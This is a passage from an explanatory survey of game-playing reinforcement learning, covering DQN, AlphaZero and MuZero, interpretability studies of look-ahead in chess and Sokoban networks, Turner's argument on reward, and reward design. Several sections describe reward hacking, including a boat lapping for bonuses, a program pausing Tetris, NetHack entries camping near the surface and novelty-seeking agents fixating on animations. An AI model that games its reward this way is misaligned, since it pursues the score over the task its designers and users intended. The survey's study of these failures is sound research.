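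DQN explored with ε-greedy play, making a random move with probability ε. This probability fell steadily from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames of a ten-million-frame training run. Using the same settings for all seven games tested, DQN beat earlier learning methods in six and an expert human player in three. A larger study followed in 2015. *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017), which replicated its results, reports that DQN did better than humans in most of the games, although its performance fluctuated during training.

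Later versions corrected particular weaknesses, including overestimation, which Bista discusses. The update uses the highest of several uncertain estimates, which is often one that happens to be too high. A variant called Double DQN reduces this error.

### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

DQN learns from play but does not search when it chooses a move. In Go, search alone had reached only amateur strength. AlphaGo, also from DeepMind, learned to judge positions and used that judgement in a Monte Carlo tree search. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in 30 million positions from expert games, then improved by playing against itself. One network proposed moves to search and another estimated the chance of winning. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016. Plaat notes that specialists had thought such a win was at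 least ten years away.

A year later, AlphaGo Zero reached a higher level without any human games. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes an account of its 40 days of training by David Silver of DeepMind. In his account, the program found the standard corner openings that people had developed over centuries, then abandoned some of them for its own, which professionals now study. Self-play makes exploration easier in Go than in Montezuma's Revenge because even a game between two random players has a winner, so the program has something to learn from at the start.

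AlphaZero applied the same approach to chess and to shogi, or Japanese chess. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a single network that takes in a position and produces two things: a probability for each move and a value between −1 and +1 for the expected result. The program improves the network by repeating four steps:

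1. It plays both sides of a game. Before each move it runs 800 simulations and records the share that went to each available move.
2. At the end, it records the result as +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss.
3. It trains the network to predict the result from each position and to give each move a probability close to its share of the simulations.
4. It uses the updated network to guide the search in the next games.

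For one position, the training minimises

(z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ

plus a small penalty that keeps the network's weights from growing too large. Here z is the result of the game and v is the network's prediction of it. For each move a, πₐ is its share of the simulations and pₐ is the probability from the network. The search usually gives better advice than the network alone because it has examined what happens next. Once the network has learned to imitate that advice, the next search starts from better proposals and can improve on them again.

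The search is a version of UCT whose selection rule, *PUCT*, also uses the network's probabilities. In the version that Schrittwieser and colleagues give, the search selects the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average result of the simulations through this move, P is the network's probability for it, N is the number of simulations that have already gone on from this state, and n is the number that chose this move. The factor c is 1.25 + ln((N + 19,653)/19,652), which barely changes in a search of ordinary size: it is 1.25 at the start and 1.29 after 800 simulations.

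Unlike UCT, PUCT may never try some moves. Suppose results lie between 0 and 1, the best move averages 0.5, and the network gives an untried move a probability of one in 1,000. The untried move scores 0.013 after 100 simulations and only 0.036 after 800, so the search ignores it. Skipping such moves saves a lot of work. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second, while the leading program Stockfish examined 70 million. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none.

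The same shortcut can make the search miss a good move. If the network gives the move almost no probability, the search doesn't examine it, so the next round of training has no data that would raise its probability. AlphaZero therefore adds random noise to the probabilities at the root during training. It also picks its training moves at random, in proportion to how many simulations each received, so it sometimes plays a move other than the one it simulated most.

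Earlier chess programs based on Monte Carlo tree search had been much weaker than those using alpha-beta. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging evaluations, as Monte Carlo tree search does, suits a neural network better than the minimax used in alpha-beta. A network occasionally makes large errors, which tend to cancel out in an average over many positions, whereas minimax can carry the largest error to the root of the search tree.

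In the lagoon race, a learned value would solve part of the lookahead problem. A search of 100 steps can't reach the finish, but it can reach the halfway point. If B is 1,000 and the network has learned from finished races, it will value the halfway point at about 366. Discounted back to the exit, that is 134, which is more than lapping is worth. If the boat has never finished a race, the network won't have learned a high value for the halfway point, and the search will choose another lap.

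### Searching a learned model

AlphaZero needs the rules of the game to work out the next position, the legal moves and when the game is over. MuZero does without them inside its search by learning a model of the game from play. Schrittwieser and colleagues divide this model into three functions:

- The first turns recent observations, such as the board or the last 32 Atari frames, into a list of numbers called the hidden state.
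- The second takes a hidden state and a possible move, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state.
- The third takes a hidden state and predicts the move probabilities and the value, as AlphaZero's network does.

The search uses the first function once, at the root, and then applies the other two repeatedly to follow imagined moves. During training, the program takes a stretch of real play, runs the model forward five steps along the moves the agent made, and corrects its predictions of rewards, values and search results. The model only has to predict what the search uses, so its hidden state doesn't have to match the true state of the game or contain enough information to redraw the screen.

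MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and did slightly better in Go. It set new records for average and median performance across the 57 Atari games and beat the previous best agent, R2D2, in 42 of them. A second version re-ran the search on old games with the newest network, so it could learn more from the same amount of play. With 200 million frames per game, its median improvement over random play was 7.3 times a human tester's. The best earlier agent with that much experience reached 4.3 times.

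Schrittwieser and colleagues also tested how much the search contributed. In Ms. Pacman, they replaced the training method with Q-learning and kept the network's size and the amount of training the same. The Q-learning agent improved more slowly and ended with a much lower score. The researchers suspect that search results are more reliable training targets than Q-learning's own estimates.

Searching longer during play helped MuZero a lot in Go, even with a hundred times as much search time as in training. In Atari the gains were small and stopped at around 100 simulations, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate there. MuZero still played Atari well with a single simulation per move, where it chose moves from the network's probabilities without looking ahead.

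### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent research has also explored other ways to obtain a model of the game. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Murphy, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper by a different Murphy, describes a language model that reads a game's rules and some sample play, then writes a Python program that computes the legal moves and the next state. Monte Carlo tree search uses that program to choose moves. People can read and test the code, which they can't easily do with MuZero's hidden states. When the language model was asked to choose moves directly, it often made illegal moves and its play was shallow.

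*Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to smaller language models. Its programs also handle games with hidden cards by generating complete game histories that fit what a player has seen. The search needs no further training once the code exists, but it depends on the code being correct. If the generated rules award points for a move that earns nothing in the real game, the search will look for that move.

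AlphaZero assumes that both players can see the full game state. *MAPLE* (2026) is one of several attempts to adapt it to hidden information. It builds on the program AlphaZe\*\*, which searches several states that could be the true one and averages the resulting move probabilities instead of the values.

Researchers are also trying to explain why MuZero's approach works. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026) examines whether this kind of model learning has mathematical guarantees in linear systems, which are far simpler than Atari games.

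AlphaProof applies the method to mathematics. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) gives the full account. The system combines a language model with AlphaZero's learning algorithm and writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. Nature Asia (2025) reports that AlphaProof trained on 80 million statements that a program had translated into Lean. Together with a geometry system, it solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) gives the score as 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Lean's check rules out invalid proofs, but it doesn't establish whether the formal statement means the same as the original problem.

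Game designers can use these agents to test games. *WallZero* (2026), which trains an AlphaZero player for the board game WallGo, notes that researchers increasingly use such programs to measure how balanced or difficult a game is, because the programs play very well and can play a great many games.

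## Whether a trained player looks ahead

Before each move, AlphaZero searches a tree of positions and compares the futures its moves could lead to. A network that takes in a position and outputs a move in one pass may work differently. Training adjusts such a network until its moves score well, but doesn't specify how it should choose them. The network might work out a line of play internally, or it might combine many rules of thumb about what good moves look like. A designer needs to know which, because a player that looks ahead can work out a way of scoring points that it has never tried.

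### Strong chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a program can play chess without searching. They took ten million games from the website Lichess and had the engine Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, about 15 billion estimates in all. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict these estimates. To play, the program predicts the value of every legal move and picks the move with the highest value. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions in their tests also appeared in the training data, so memorised answers can't explain its results on the puzzles.

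Ruoss and colleagues also compared other programs with and without search, including Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's method. The tournament ratings below are not comparable with the Lichess rating. A 400-point rating lead means the stronger player should score about 91%.

| Player | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy network only | 1777 | 56.1% |
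| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy network only | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Ruoss and colleagues' network, no search | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |

Search clearly makes play much stronger, but the networks play well enough without it to raise the question of what they compute. The new network sometimes played indecisively in winning positions, which could mean that it doesn't look ahead, or could result from training data that gave every forced mate the same value of 100%. In one game against a human, a smaller version with 9 million parameters could force checkmate in three moves but chose a move that led to mate in five. Even if a network had worked out both mates, its training would not have favoured the shorter one. Because these networks have no record of their earlier moves,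 they can also start one winning plan, switch to another, and end up with a draw or even a loss.

The effect of a network's depth is also ambiguous evidence of looking ahead. Each layer can build on the results of the one before, so more layers could allow a longer line of calculation. Among smaller networks of equal size, one with 16 layers solved 81.3% of puzzles and one with two layers solved 54.7%. But four layers did worse than two, and 32 did no better than 16. Playing strength can't settle whether a network looks ahead, so other researchers have examined the networks' internal calculations.

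### Future moves inside a chess network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela's policy network with the search switched off. The network has 15 layers and keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares, which lets researchers test how much each square matters to the decision. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one did not. In one of them, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and a white rook gives checkmate on h4. The rook's move is the third, counting both players' moves.

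For each puzzle, they made a slightly altered copy, for example by adding or removing a piece, so that the network rated the original solution much lower. They ran the network on both versions. Then they copied the numbers for one square in one layer from the altered run into the original run, and measured how much less likely the correct first move became.

Copying the layer 10 numbers for the third move's destination, h4 in the example, lowered the log-odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, which would take a probability of 50% down to 13%. Copying those for the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, lowered the log-odds by 0.55 on average, which would take 50% down to about 37%. The network's choice of the knight move therefore depends on information at the square where the rook would land two moves later.

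Jenner and colleagues also found a component that carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. Setting one number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million similar numbers in the network, lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. They trained a simple classifier to read the third move's destination from the network's internal numbers. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a classifier trained on a network with random weights.

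These three signs of look-ahead are fairly independent, but they come only from hard puzzles that the network solves. The experiments followed one line of play per puzzle, so they don't show that the network compares alternatives. The network also learned to reproduce the results of searches by an earlier version of Leela, rather than learning directly from wins and losses, and this may have made look-ahead unusually useful to it.

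Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves and found similar traces, though those for the seventh were faint. He also examined 609 puzzles with two lines of play that the network rated about equally. Interfering with the third move of one line often made the network more likely to start the other, which suggests that it weighs alternatives. Cruz acknowledges that his methods can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

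### Plans in a Sokoban agent

The case for learned planning is stronger in an agent whose training involved no search. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied such an agent, which plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small maze. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent trained on 250 million moves without a model of the game. Its network has three layers, runs them three times before each move, and keeps its internal state from one move to the next.

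Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. To look for such sequences, they trained simple classifiers on the numbers the network computes for each square. The classifiers predicted from which direction the agent would next step onto the square and in which direction it would next push a box off it. These classifiers did far better than ones given only the board, and their combined predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

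The predicted routes also came closer to what the agent later did when the researchers made it stand still for the first five steps, which gave its network 15 extra runs. Examples show routes growing forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at once, and the agent abandoning a direct route that turned out to be blocked. The evidence that the agent evaluates plans comes largely from examples like these, so it is weaker than the evidence that it forms plans.

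To test whether the plans affect the agent's behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They then altered the network's numbers to represent the long route. Changes to the final layer made the agent walk the long way in 98.8% of attempts and push a box the long way in 80.6%. Random changes of similar size did so in 27.8% and 4.1% of attempts, respectively.

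Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out part of the mechanism in another network of the same design. Certain channels, or groups of numbers, mark the direction in which a box or the agent will move from each square. The network's weights extend these markings one square at a time, and obstacles produce negative values that travel back along a route and erase its last steps. Repeatedly clearing the stored contents of the 59 channels that hold routes reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, while clearing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. After the researchers multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4, the agent, trained only on 10 × 10 boards, solved a 40 × 40 level.

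Learning from rewards alone can therefore produce something close to a search procedure. Sokoban makes this relatively easy because the game is played on a grid and the network's internal layout matches that grid. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a simplified Pac-Man and in a Sokoban agent with a different kind of network, but they left open whether an ordinary agent in an ordinary environment would learn to plan.

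### When the network finds the move and doesn't play it

Even a network that looks ahead may not act on the result. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, extracted a move from every layer of the Leela network that Jenner and colleagues had studied. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer gave the correct move but the final output was a different move. The network showed signs of look-ahead on these puzzles too, although they were somewhat weaker.

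Leela's network also estimates who will win. In 97.0% of these puzzles, its estimate was more favourable after the correct move than after the move it chose. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually chose a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safe play, which is sensible in most games but wrong in these puzzles. When they altered the network's numbers to reduce this preference, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

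The researchers ran Leela's training search on the same positions, and it ranked the correct move first in 99.4% of them, so the training objective did not cause the errors. If these positions had come up in training, the network would have been trained towards the correct move. They probably never did, so it applied a pattern that had worked in other positions. The full program also found the correct moves when given enough search during play. A player that outputs a move in one pass can therefore fail to maximise even its own estimate of the result.

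### Whether agents pursue reward

If a trained player doesn't always choose what it rates most highly, reward is less obviously its goal. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that reinforcement learning doesn't generally produce agents that pursue reward for its own sake. In the policy-gradient update, the return determines how strongly training pushes the policy towards the moves in an episode, but the policy need not represent the return.

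Turner's example is a robot that learns to put rubbish in a bin because a person presses a reward button whenever it does so. Each press strengthens whatever makes the robot recognise rubbish and pick it up. If the robot later works out that the button changes its behaviour, it still has no particular reason to press it, because training has strengthened its tendency to deal with rubbish, not to seek button presses. Turner originally wrote that reward strengthens the computations that came before it. He later withdrew this claim as not true in general, and now describes reward as making certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation.

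He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. By this definition, a boat that laps the lagoon for points isn't necessarily a reward optimiser. To find out, its designer would have to offer it a choice between bonuses that give no points and points that come without bonuses. None of the chess or Sokoban experiments above gave an agent this choice. Reward hacking is compatible with Turner's argument because an agent can repeat an exploit that training reinforced even if reward isn't its goal.

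A common reply is that training selects for reward. It moves towards policies that earn more, so the surviving policies should behave as though they were maximising reward, whatever their internal workings. Turner answers that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, training favours agents that seek red objects as much as it favours agents that seek reward. He adds that evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet most people don't make that their overriding aim.

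The argument from selection is convincing for situations common in training. To predict what a well-trained boat will do in the lagoon, a designer can reasonably start by working out what scores best there. The argument is much weaker for unfamiliar situations, where going for red objects and going for reward can lead to different places. It gets stronger as training becomes more varied, because fewer things then accompany reward every time. Turner concedes that training an agent on many unrelated tasks might reinforce thinking about reward in all of them. He also says he had not analysed language models that learn from text before reinforcement learning begins.

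Another reply is that some agents are explicitly programmed to maximise an estimate of reward, so nobody needs to look inside them for a hidden goal. Murphy's Nintendo program compared possible futures by a numerical objective and chose the best. MuZero's search uses predicted rewards and values, and a Q-learning agent normally takes the move with the highest estimated return. In a note added in 2023, Turner limited his essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, although he suggests in the essay that its main lessons apply more widely.

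Turner accepts that some learning methods are guaranteed to find the policy with the highest return if they explore enough. He considers this irrelevant to the real world, where an agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. That objection is weaker in games. An agent can lose a million times and use up only computing time, and in a game as small as the lagoon race it can try everything. Even so, a game-playing agent can fall far short of the guarantee, as the boat that never discovers the finishing bonus does.

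Some of the disagreement comes from using "optimisation" for two different processes. The essay *two notions of a goal* distinguishes optimisation during training from optimisation in action. A training algorithm can maximise reward while the policy it produces does something else. Once training stops, only the policy's way of choosing moves remains. Both processes run at once in an agent that keeps learning while it acts.

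### Found exploits and reinforced exploits

Whether an agent looks ahead affects how it can come to use an exploit. A searcher can find an exploit by computing that it leads to a better score, even if it has never received a point for it. Murphy's program came to pause Tetris in this way. A policy without lookahead has to come across the exploit, or something similar, during training and receive reward for it, which reinforces the behaviour.

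In the lagoon race, a program that searches 100 steps ahead laps the lagoon in its first game. A boat that learns without a model has to complete a lap by accident before it can learn that lapping scores best. If the designer then adds a bonus worth 500 points, 40 steps from the exit in a direction the boat never takes, the search program goes there at once, as long as its simulator includes the bonus. A policy that has finished training ignores the bonus unless it looks enough like the old ones to trigger the same behaviour.

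The opposite change also distinguishes a searcher from a trained policy. Suppose the lagoon's bonuses still appear but no longer give points. A searcher that can reach the finish stops lapping immediately, while a policy that is no longer learning keeps lapping forever. If the boat continues learning with the settings from the previous section, and has already learned that finishing is worth 40, its estimate for lapping falls by 13% per lap, from 85 to 74 to 64. After six laps without points, the estimate is 37, which is less than the value of finishing, so the boat heads for the finish line.

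Many agents fall between these cases. MuZero searches, but in a model it has learned from play. It can combine familiar moves into a sequence it has never tried, but it can't plan for a bonus its model doesn't predict. The Sokoban agent has no separate search program, yet it works out new routes in unfamiliar levels. Such an agent could find a new way to reach a goal it learned in training, but it couldn't detect that the designer had changed what earns points, because its network receives only the board.

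This affects where a designer should look for trouble. An exploit reinforced in training should have left a trace in the training records, since the agent must have received reward for it or for something like it, but an exploit found by search may leave none. A searcher's behaviour can also change without retraining, because on a faster computer it can examine more moves.

### Telling the two apart

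To find out whether an agent looks ahead, the designer has to change something and compare the results. Watching the agent repeat an exploit isn't enough, because the searcher and the trained policy both go round the lagoon in the same way.

| Test | An agent that searches | A policy that repeats reinforced play |
|---|---|---|
| Change what earns points, without retraining | Adapts at once if its simulator includes the change | Continues as before |
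| Allow more computation per move | May choose a different move | Chooses the same move, if it uses a single pass |
| Block a route far from the agent | Changes its first move if the plan no longer works | Changes only if training taught it to respond to such a block |
| Look for the first use of the exploit | May find it in the first game | Finds rewarded examples, or similar ones, in the training records |

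The Sokoban agent behaves like a searcher in some of these tests. It solves more levels when given extra time, and it changes its plans when walls appear or disappear during play. The test with altered points should still show that it is a trained policy. If an agent does not improve with extra computation, that result is less informative, because MuZero searches but gained little from searching longer in Atari.

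Blocking a distant route is the easiest test to misread. A policy might have learned the right first move for many similar blocks during training, which is the pattern matching that Cruz could not rule out. The result is stronger evidence of looking ahead if the level is unlike anything in the training data. It is stronger still if researchers can read the planned route from the network, as Bush and colleagues did, and change the agent's behaviour by editing that route.

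## Choosing what earns points and how the game ends

Before an agent plays, the designer has to decide what earns points, how many, and what ends an episode. Designers have good reasons for each of the usual choices, but any of them can make an unintended strategy score highest.

### Winning, or winning by more

If the intended task is only to win, a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss matches it exactly. In Go, the designer could also reward the winning margin, because the players count their points at the end.

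Kierulf points out in *Wishful Thinking* that AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning and ignored the margin. When it was ahead, it sometimes made moves that looked careless. Hasegawa-Johnson's lecture slides, *Reward Hacking*, give the example of move 167 in the second game against Lee Sedol. Most observers thought the move was a mistake, but later analysis suggested that it made a very narrow win much more likely. The Go commentator An Younggil suggested treating such moves as a declaration of victory.

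The two rewards lead to different play. Suppose one move wins by half a point 95% of the time and loses by half a point otherwise, while another wins by 20 points 80% of the time and loses by 20 points otherwise. If the reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the first move has an expected reward of 0.9 and the second 0.6, so the agent chooses the first. If the reward is the margin, the expected rewards are 0.45 and 12, so the agent chooses the second and loses four times as often.

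Rewarding only the win has a cost too. The chance of winning can be modelled as an S-shaped function of the lead:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−kd))

Here d is the lead in points and k sets how quickly a lead becomes decisive. With k = 0.5, giving away two points in an even game lowers the chance of winning from 50% to 27%. With a 20-point lead, the same mistake lowers it from 99.995% to 99.988%. A network's estimates are too imprecise to show such a small difference, so the program has almost no basis for choosing the better move. In AlphaGo's games against itself, a side that led by 1.5 or 2.5 points with 20 moves to go often won by only half a point, the smallest possible margin.

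The curve is just as flat for a player who is far behind, where the flatness does more harm. AlphaGo lost the fourth game against Lee, and Kierulf describes how its play deteriorated once it could no longer find a clear way to win. Moves 87 and 161 were threats that Lee could easily answer, and such moves either lost points or used up future opportunities. A program that took the margin into account would still have had a reason to avoid them.

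SAI, a later Go program built on AlphaGo's method, can aim both to win and to score as many points as possible. It estimates the chance of winning for different numbers of bonus points. When it is far ahead or behind, it can judge moves as if the score were closer. Each point then has a larger effect on the chance of winning, which makes good moves easier to identify. SAI has beaten a professional player.

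### The game's own score

An agent that never wins can't learn from a reward given only for winning. NetHack, a dungeon game first released in 1987, is an extreme case. To win, or "ascend", the player has to go down through around 50 levels, fetch an amulet and return to the surface. This can take hundreds of thousands of steps, and a player whose character dies has to start again in a new dungeon. Dharna and colleagues explain that researchers commonly train NetHack agents on the in-game score because ascension is too rare to learn from. The score rewards smaller achievements, including killing monsters, collecting gold and reaching deeper levels.

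*Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports on a competition that tested this choice. It attracted 631 submissions, both trained agents and hand-coded bots. The organisers ranked entries first by ascensions and then by median score across their games. No entry came close to ascending, so the median score decided the order.

The organisers had reasonable grounds for using the score, since a sample of 20,000 human games that ended in ascension had an average score of 6.98 million. But score and ascension are only loosely linked. A player can ascend with as few as 12,200 points, and some experts try to win with the lowest score they can.

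Some high-scoring entries in the competition deliberately stayed on the top levels of the dungeon. Dharna and colleagues report that they killed monsters there repeatedly instead of progressing towards ascension. This protected weak characters from the dangerous monsters further down, but a character who doesn't explore can easily run out of food. The winning bot most often died while fainting from hunger, which accounted for 32% of its deaths.

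Ranking entrants by median score made caution more attractive. Suppose a character who stays near the surface always scores 4,000, while one who goes deeper scores 1,000 in 60% of games and 100,000 in the other 40%. Going deeper has a higher average, 40,600, but a median of 1,000, so an entrant who wants a high ranking keeps the character near the surface.

Some entries also quit a game once they reached a certain score, which left more time for the remaining games. The bot in second place quit 44% of its games, and the best entry that used a neural network quit 46%. Further points in a game already well above the median would not have improved their ranking.

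Learning can't fully explain the camping, although Dharna and colleagues say that the agents learned it. Hand-coded bots took the top three places, and the best neural entry was a hybrid in which people had written the rules for choosing between skills. At least some of the camping must therefore have come from programmers who understood the ranking, which suggests that a faulty score can mislead people as well as learning algorithms.

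The winning bot's median score was 5,300, a record for this version of the task but only just above beginner level for a human player. Hambro and colleagues suggest that future competitions could record which achievements an agent has reached, so that the ranking better reflects progress towards ascension.

### Clipped rewards

Even when the game's score is a good measure, its size can make learning difficult. In Pong, no reward is larger than 1, while in Ms. Pac-Man a single ghost can be worth 1,600. Larger errors produce larger corrections to the network, so a learning rate that works in Pong can cause wild changes in Ms. Pac-Man. DQN avoided this by *clipping* every reward to between −1 and 1, the rescaling mentioned earlier.

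An agent trained on clipped rewards learns to collect rewards often, regardless of their size. In the lagoon race with a discount factor of 0.99 and a finishing bonus of 1,000, finishing is worth 134 and lapping 85. Clipping reduces both the 30 points for a lap and the 1,000 for finishing to 1. Finishing is then worth 0.13 and lapping 2.8, and raising the finishing bonus doesn't change these values.

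van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, developed a method called *Pop-Art* that lets an agent learn from the original rewards. It rescales each training target Y:

Ỹ = (Y − μ) / σ

Here μ is a running average of recent targets and σ measures how widely they vary. The network learns the rescaled target Ỹ, and the program converts the network's output back to the original scale by multiplying by σ and adding μ.

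Changing μ and σ would normally distort the values the network had already learned. Suppose μ is 0 and σ is 1, and the network gives a state a value of 10. If a few large rewards then raise μ to 50 and σ to 100, the program would convert the same output into 100 × 10 + 50 = 1,050. Pop-Art prevents this by adjusting the network's last layer at the same time, so that the output becomes −0.4 and the converted value is still 100 × (−0.4) + 50 = 10.

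The researchers trained a version of DQN on 57 Atari games with either clipping or Pop-Art. They also measured the size of the training updates. Excluding the most extreme 5% of games, the typical update size varied across games by a factor of more than a million with the original rewards, almost 10,000 with clipping and less than 100 with Pop-Art.

Removing clipping changed how the agents played. In Ms. Pac-Man, the clipped agent did not favour ghosts over pellets, while the Pop-Art agent hunted ghosts and scored more. In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art agent quickly shot the mothership, which earned many points and took it to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, but this safer strategy scored more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute the result partly to the discount factor of 0.99, which limited both agents to considering the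 next dozen seconds or so. The Pop-Art agent had a more accurate reward but could not take account of what happened after it reached the next level.

Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping in 32 of the 57 games. On a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%, the median difference was +0.4% and the mean was +34%, so scores changed little in the typical game but greatly in a few. Pop-Art scored much higher than clipping in Gopher and Centipede, but substantially lower in Video Pinball and Star Gunner.

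Later studies also found that agents scored higher with clipping, even though it is a crude method. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) trained single agents to play all 57 games. With Pop-Art, the median score was 110% of the human level when rewards were clipped and 101% when they were not. Without Pop-Art, the figures were about 60% and close to 0%. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) found that clipping gave a significantly higher mean score than the alternatives it tested, and explained that counting rewards regardless of size happens to suit the design of many Atari games.

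That holds for Atari, but a designer working on another game can't rely on it. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that clipping, like discounting, trains agents on a different objective from the one researchers use to evaluate them. Designers can also compress large values instead of cutting them off. For example, if the agent learns something close to the square root of each value, 1,600 becomes about 40 and 10 becomes about 3, so the larger value still counts for more. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that compression became the dominant way to train Atari agents on unclipped rewards.

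### Novelty bonuses

Clipping or rescaling rewards does not help an agent that never receives any. In the role-playing game Pokémon Red, an agent may take tens of thousands of actions before it beats a gym leader and earns a badge. A designer can encourage it to explore by adding a *novelty bonus*, a reward for reaching something it has not seen before.

In an account that Dharna and colleagues published, Whidden describes his first attempt at training an agent to play Pokémon Red. His program stored shrunken copies of the screens the agent had seen and, at each step, compared the current screen with them. If none was similar enough, the program rewarded the agent and stored the new screen.

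At first this worked well, and the agent soon left the starting room. But it then stayed in one part of the first town, where the animated water, flowers and walking characters combined in so many ways that the screen kept looking new. It could collect bonuses more easily there than by walking to the next town.

Whidden fixed the problem by raising the threshold, so that a screen had to differ more from the stored ones to count as new. Suppose the animations change the screen by up to 5 units and a new place changes it by at least 40. With a threshold of 3, the agent receives rewards for watching the flowers, but raising the threshold to 20 means it has to go somewhere else to earn them. This works because the two ranges don't overlap. In a game where a small change on the screen could mean an important discovery, such as a key appearing in a room, a higher threshold might also prevent the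 agent from being rewarded for the discovery.

Researchers call this the "noisy TV" problem, after an imaginary agent that watches a television forever because the picture keeps changing. Dharna and colleagues consider another remedy in which the agent gets a description of what is on the screen instead of the pixels. An agent told only that there are flowers would not notice them moving. But Dharna and colleagues warn that the agent might find another source of endless novelty in the descriptions.

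Go-Explore also searches for new places, but it doesn't rely on rewarding the agent with a bonus for finding them. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2021) describe the program in *First return, then explore*. It keeps an archive of the states it has visited, restores the emulator to one of them and explores from there with random moves. It then trains a policy on the best routes it has found. In Montezuma's Revenge, this policy averaged 43,791 points, while the best earlier agent had reached 11,618.

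Go-Explore still needs a rule for what counts as new. It shrinks each screen and treats similar results as the same place. The screens must shrink enough to keep near-duplicates from filling the archive, but not so much that all frames count as one place and there are no new places to find. Go-Explore therefore keeps adjusting the amount of shrinking during play, using recently discovered screens, whereas Whidden chose his threshold by hand.

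### Step costs

A designer who wants the agent to hurry can subtract a small number of points for every step, so that a short route to the goal scores more than a long one. But the penalty also makes every way of ending the game more attractive, including bad ones.

Suppose an agent loses 1 point for each step it takes. The goal is 30 steps away and earns 15 points, so reaching it gives a total of 15 − 30 = −15. A pit is two steps away. Falling in loses 10 points and ends the game, which gives a total of −10 − 2 = −12, so the agent scores higher by jumping into the pit.

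The designer could make the goal the better choice in several ways. Any one of these changes is enough:

- pay more than 18 for the goal;
- charge more than 13 for the pit;
- charge less than about 0.89 per step.

The last figure comes from comparing the two totals. With a penalty of c points per step, reaching the goal scores 15 − 30c and falling into the pit scores −10 − 2c, so the goal is better if 28c is less than 25.

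That may still not be enough for an agent that learns by trial and error. If an episode lasts at most 200 steps, an agent that has not yet found the goal can only compare falling into the pit with wandering until time runs out.

| Cost per step | Reach the goal | Jump into the pit | Wander for 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −15 | −12 | −200 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −11 | −100 |
| 0.04 | 13.8 | −10.08 | −8 |

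With a penalty of 0.5 per step, reaching the goal scores best by a wide margin. But the agent is likely to discover the pit long before the goal, and jumping in scores 89 points more than wandering. If it learns to jump in every time, it stops exploring and never finds the goal. Wandering beats the pit only when the penalty falls below about 0.05 per step. The agent then has much less incentive to be quick, since a ten-step detour loses it less than half a point.

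Discounting can also make the agent hurry. With no step cost and γ = 0.99, the goal is worth about 11.2 at the start, the pit −9.9 and wandering 0. The goal would be worth only 8.3 if the route to it took 60 steps instead of 30, so the agent still prefers the shorter route. It has no reason to end the game early, because surviving carries no penalty.

Some games penalise slow play. In the Atari game Skiing, slow runs down the course produce large negative scores. Ecoffet and colleagues note that the game's rewards make it notoriously hard for agents to learn. The best earlier agent under their test conditions averaged −10,386, much worse than the human average of −4,336. Go-Explore reached −3,660.

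### Deaths and spare lives

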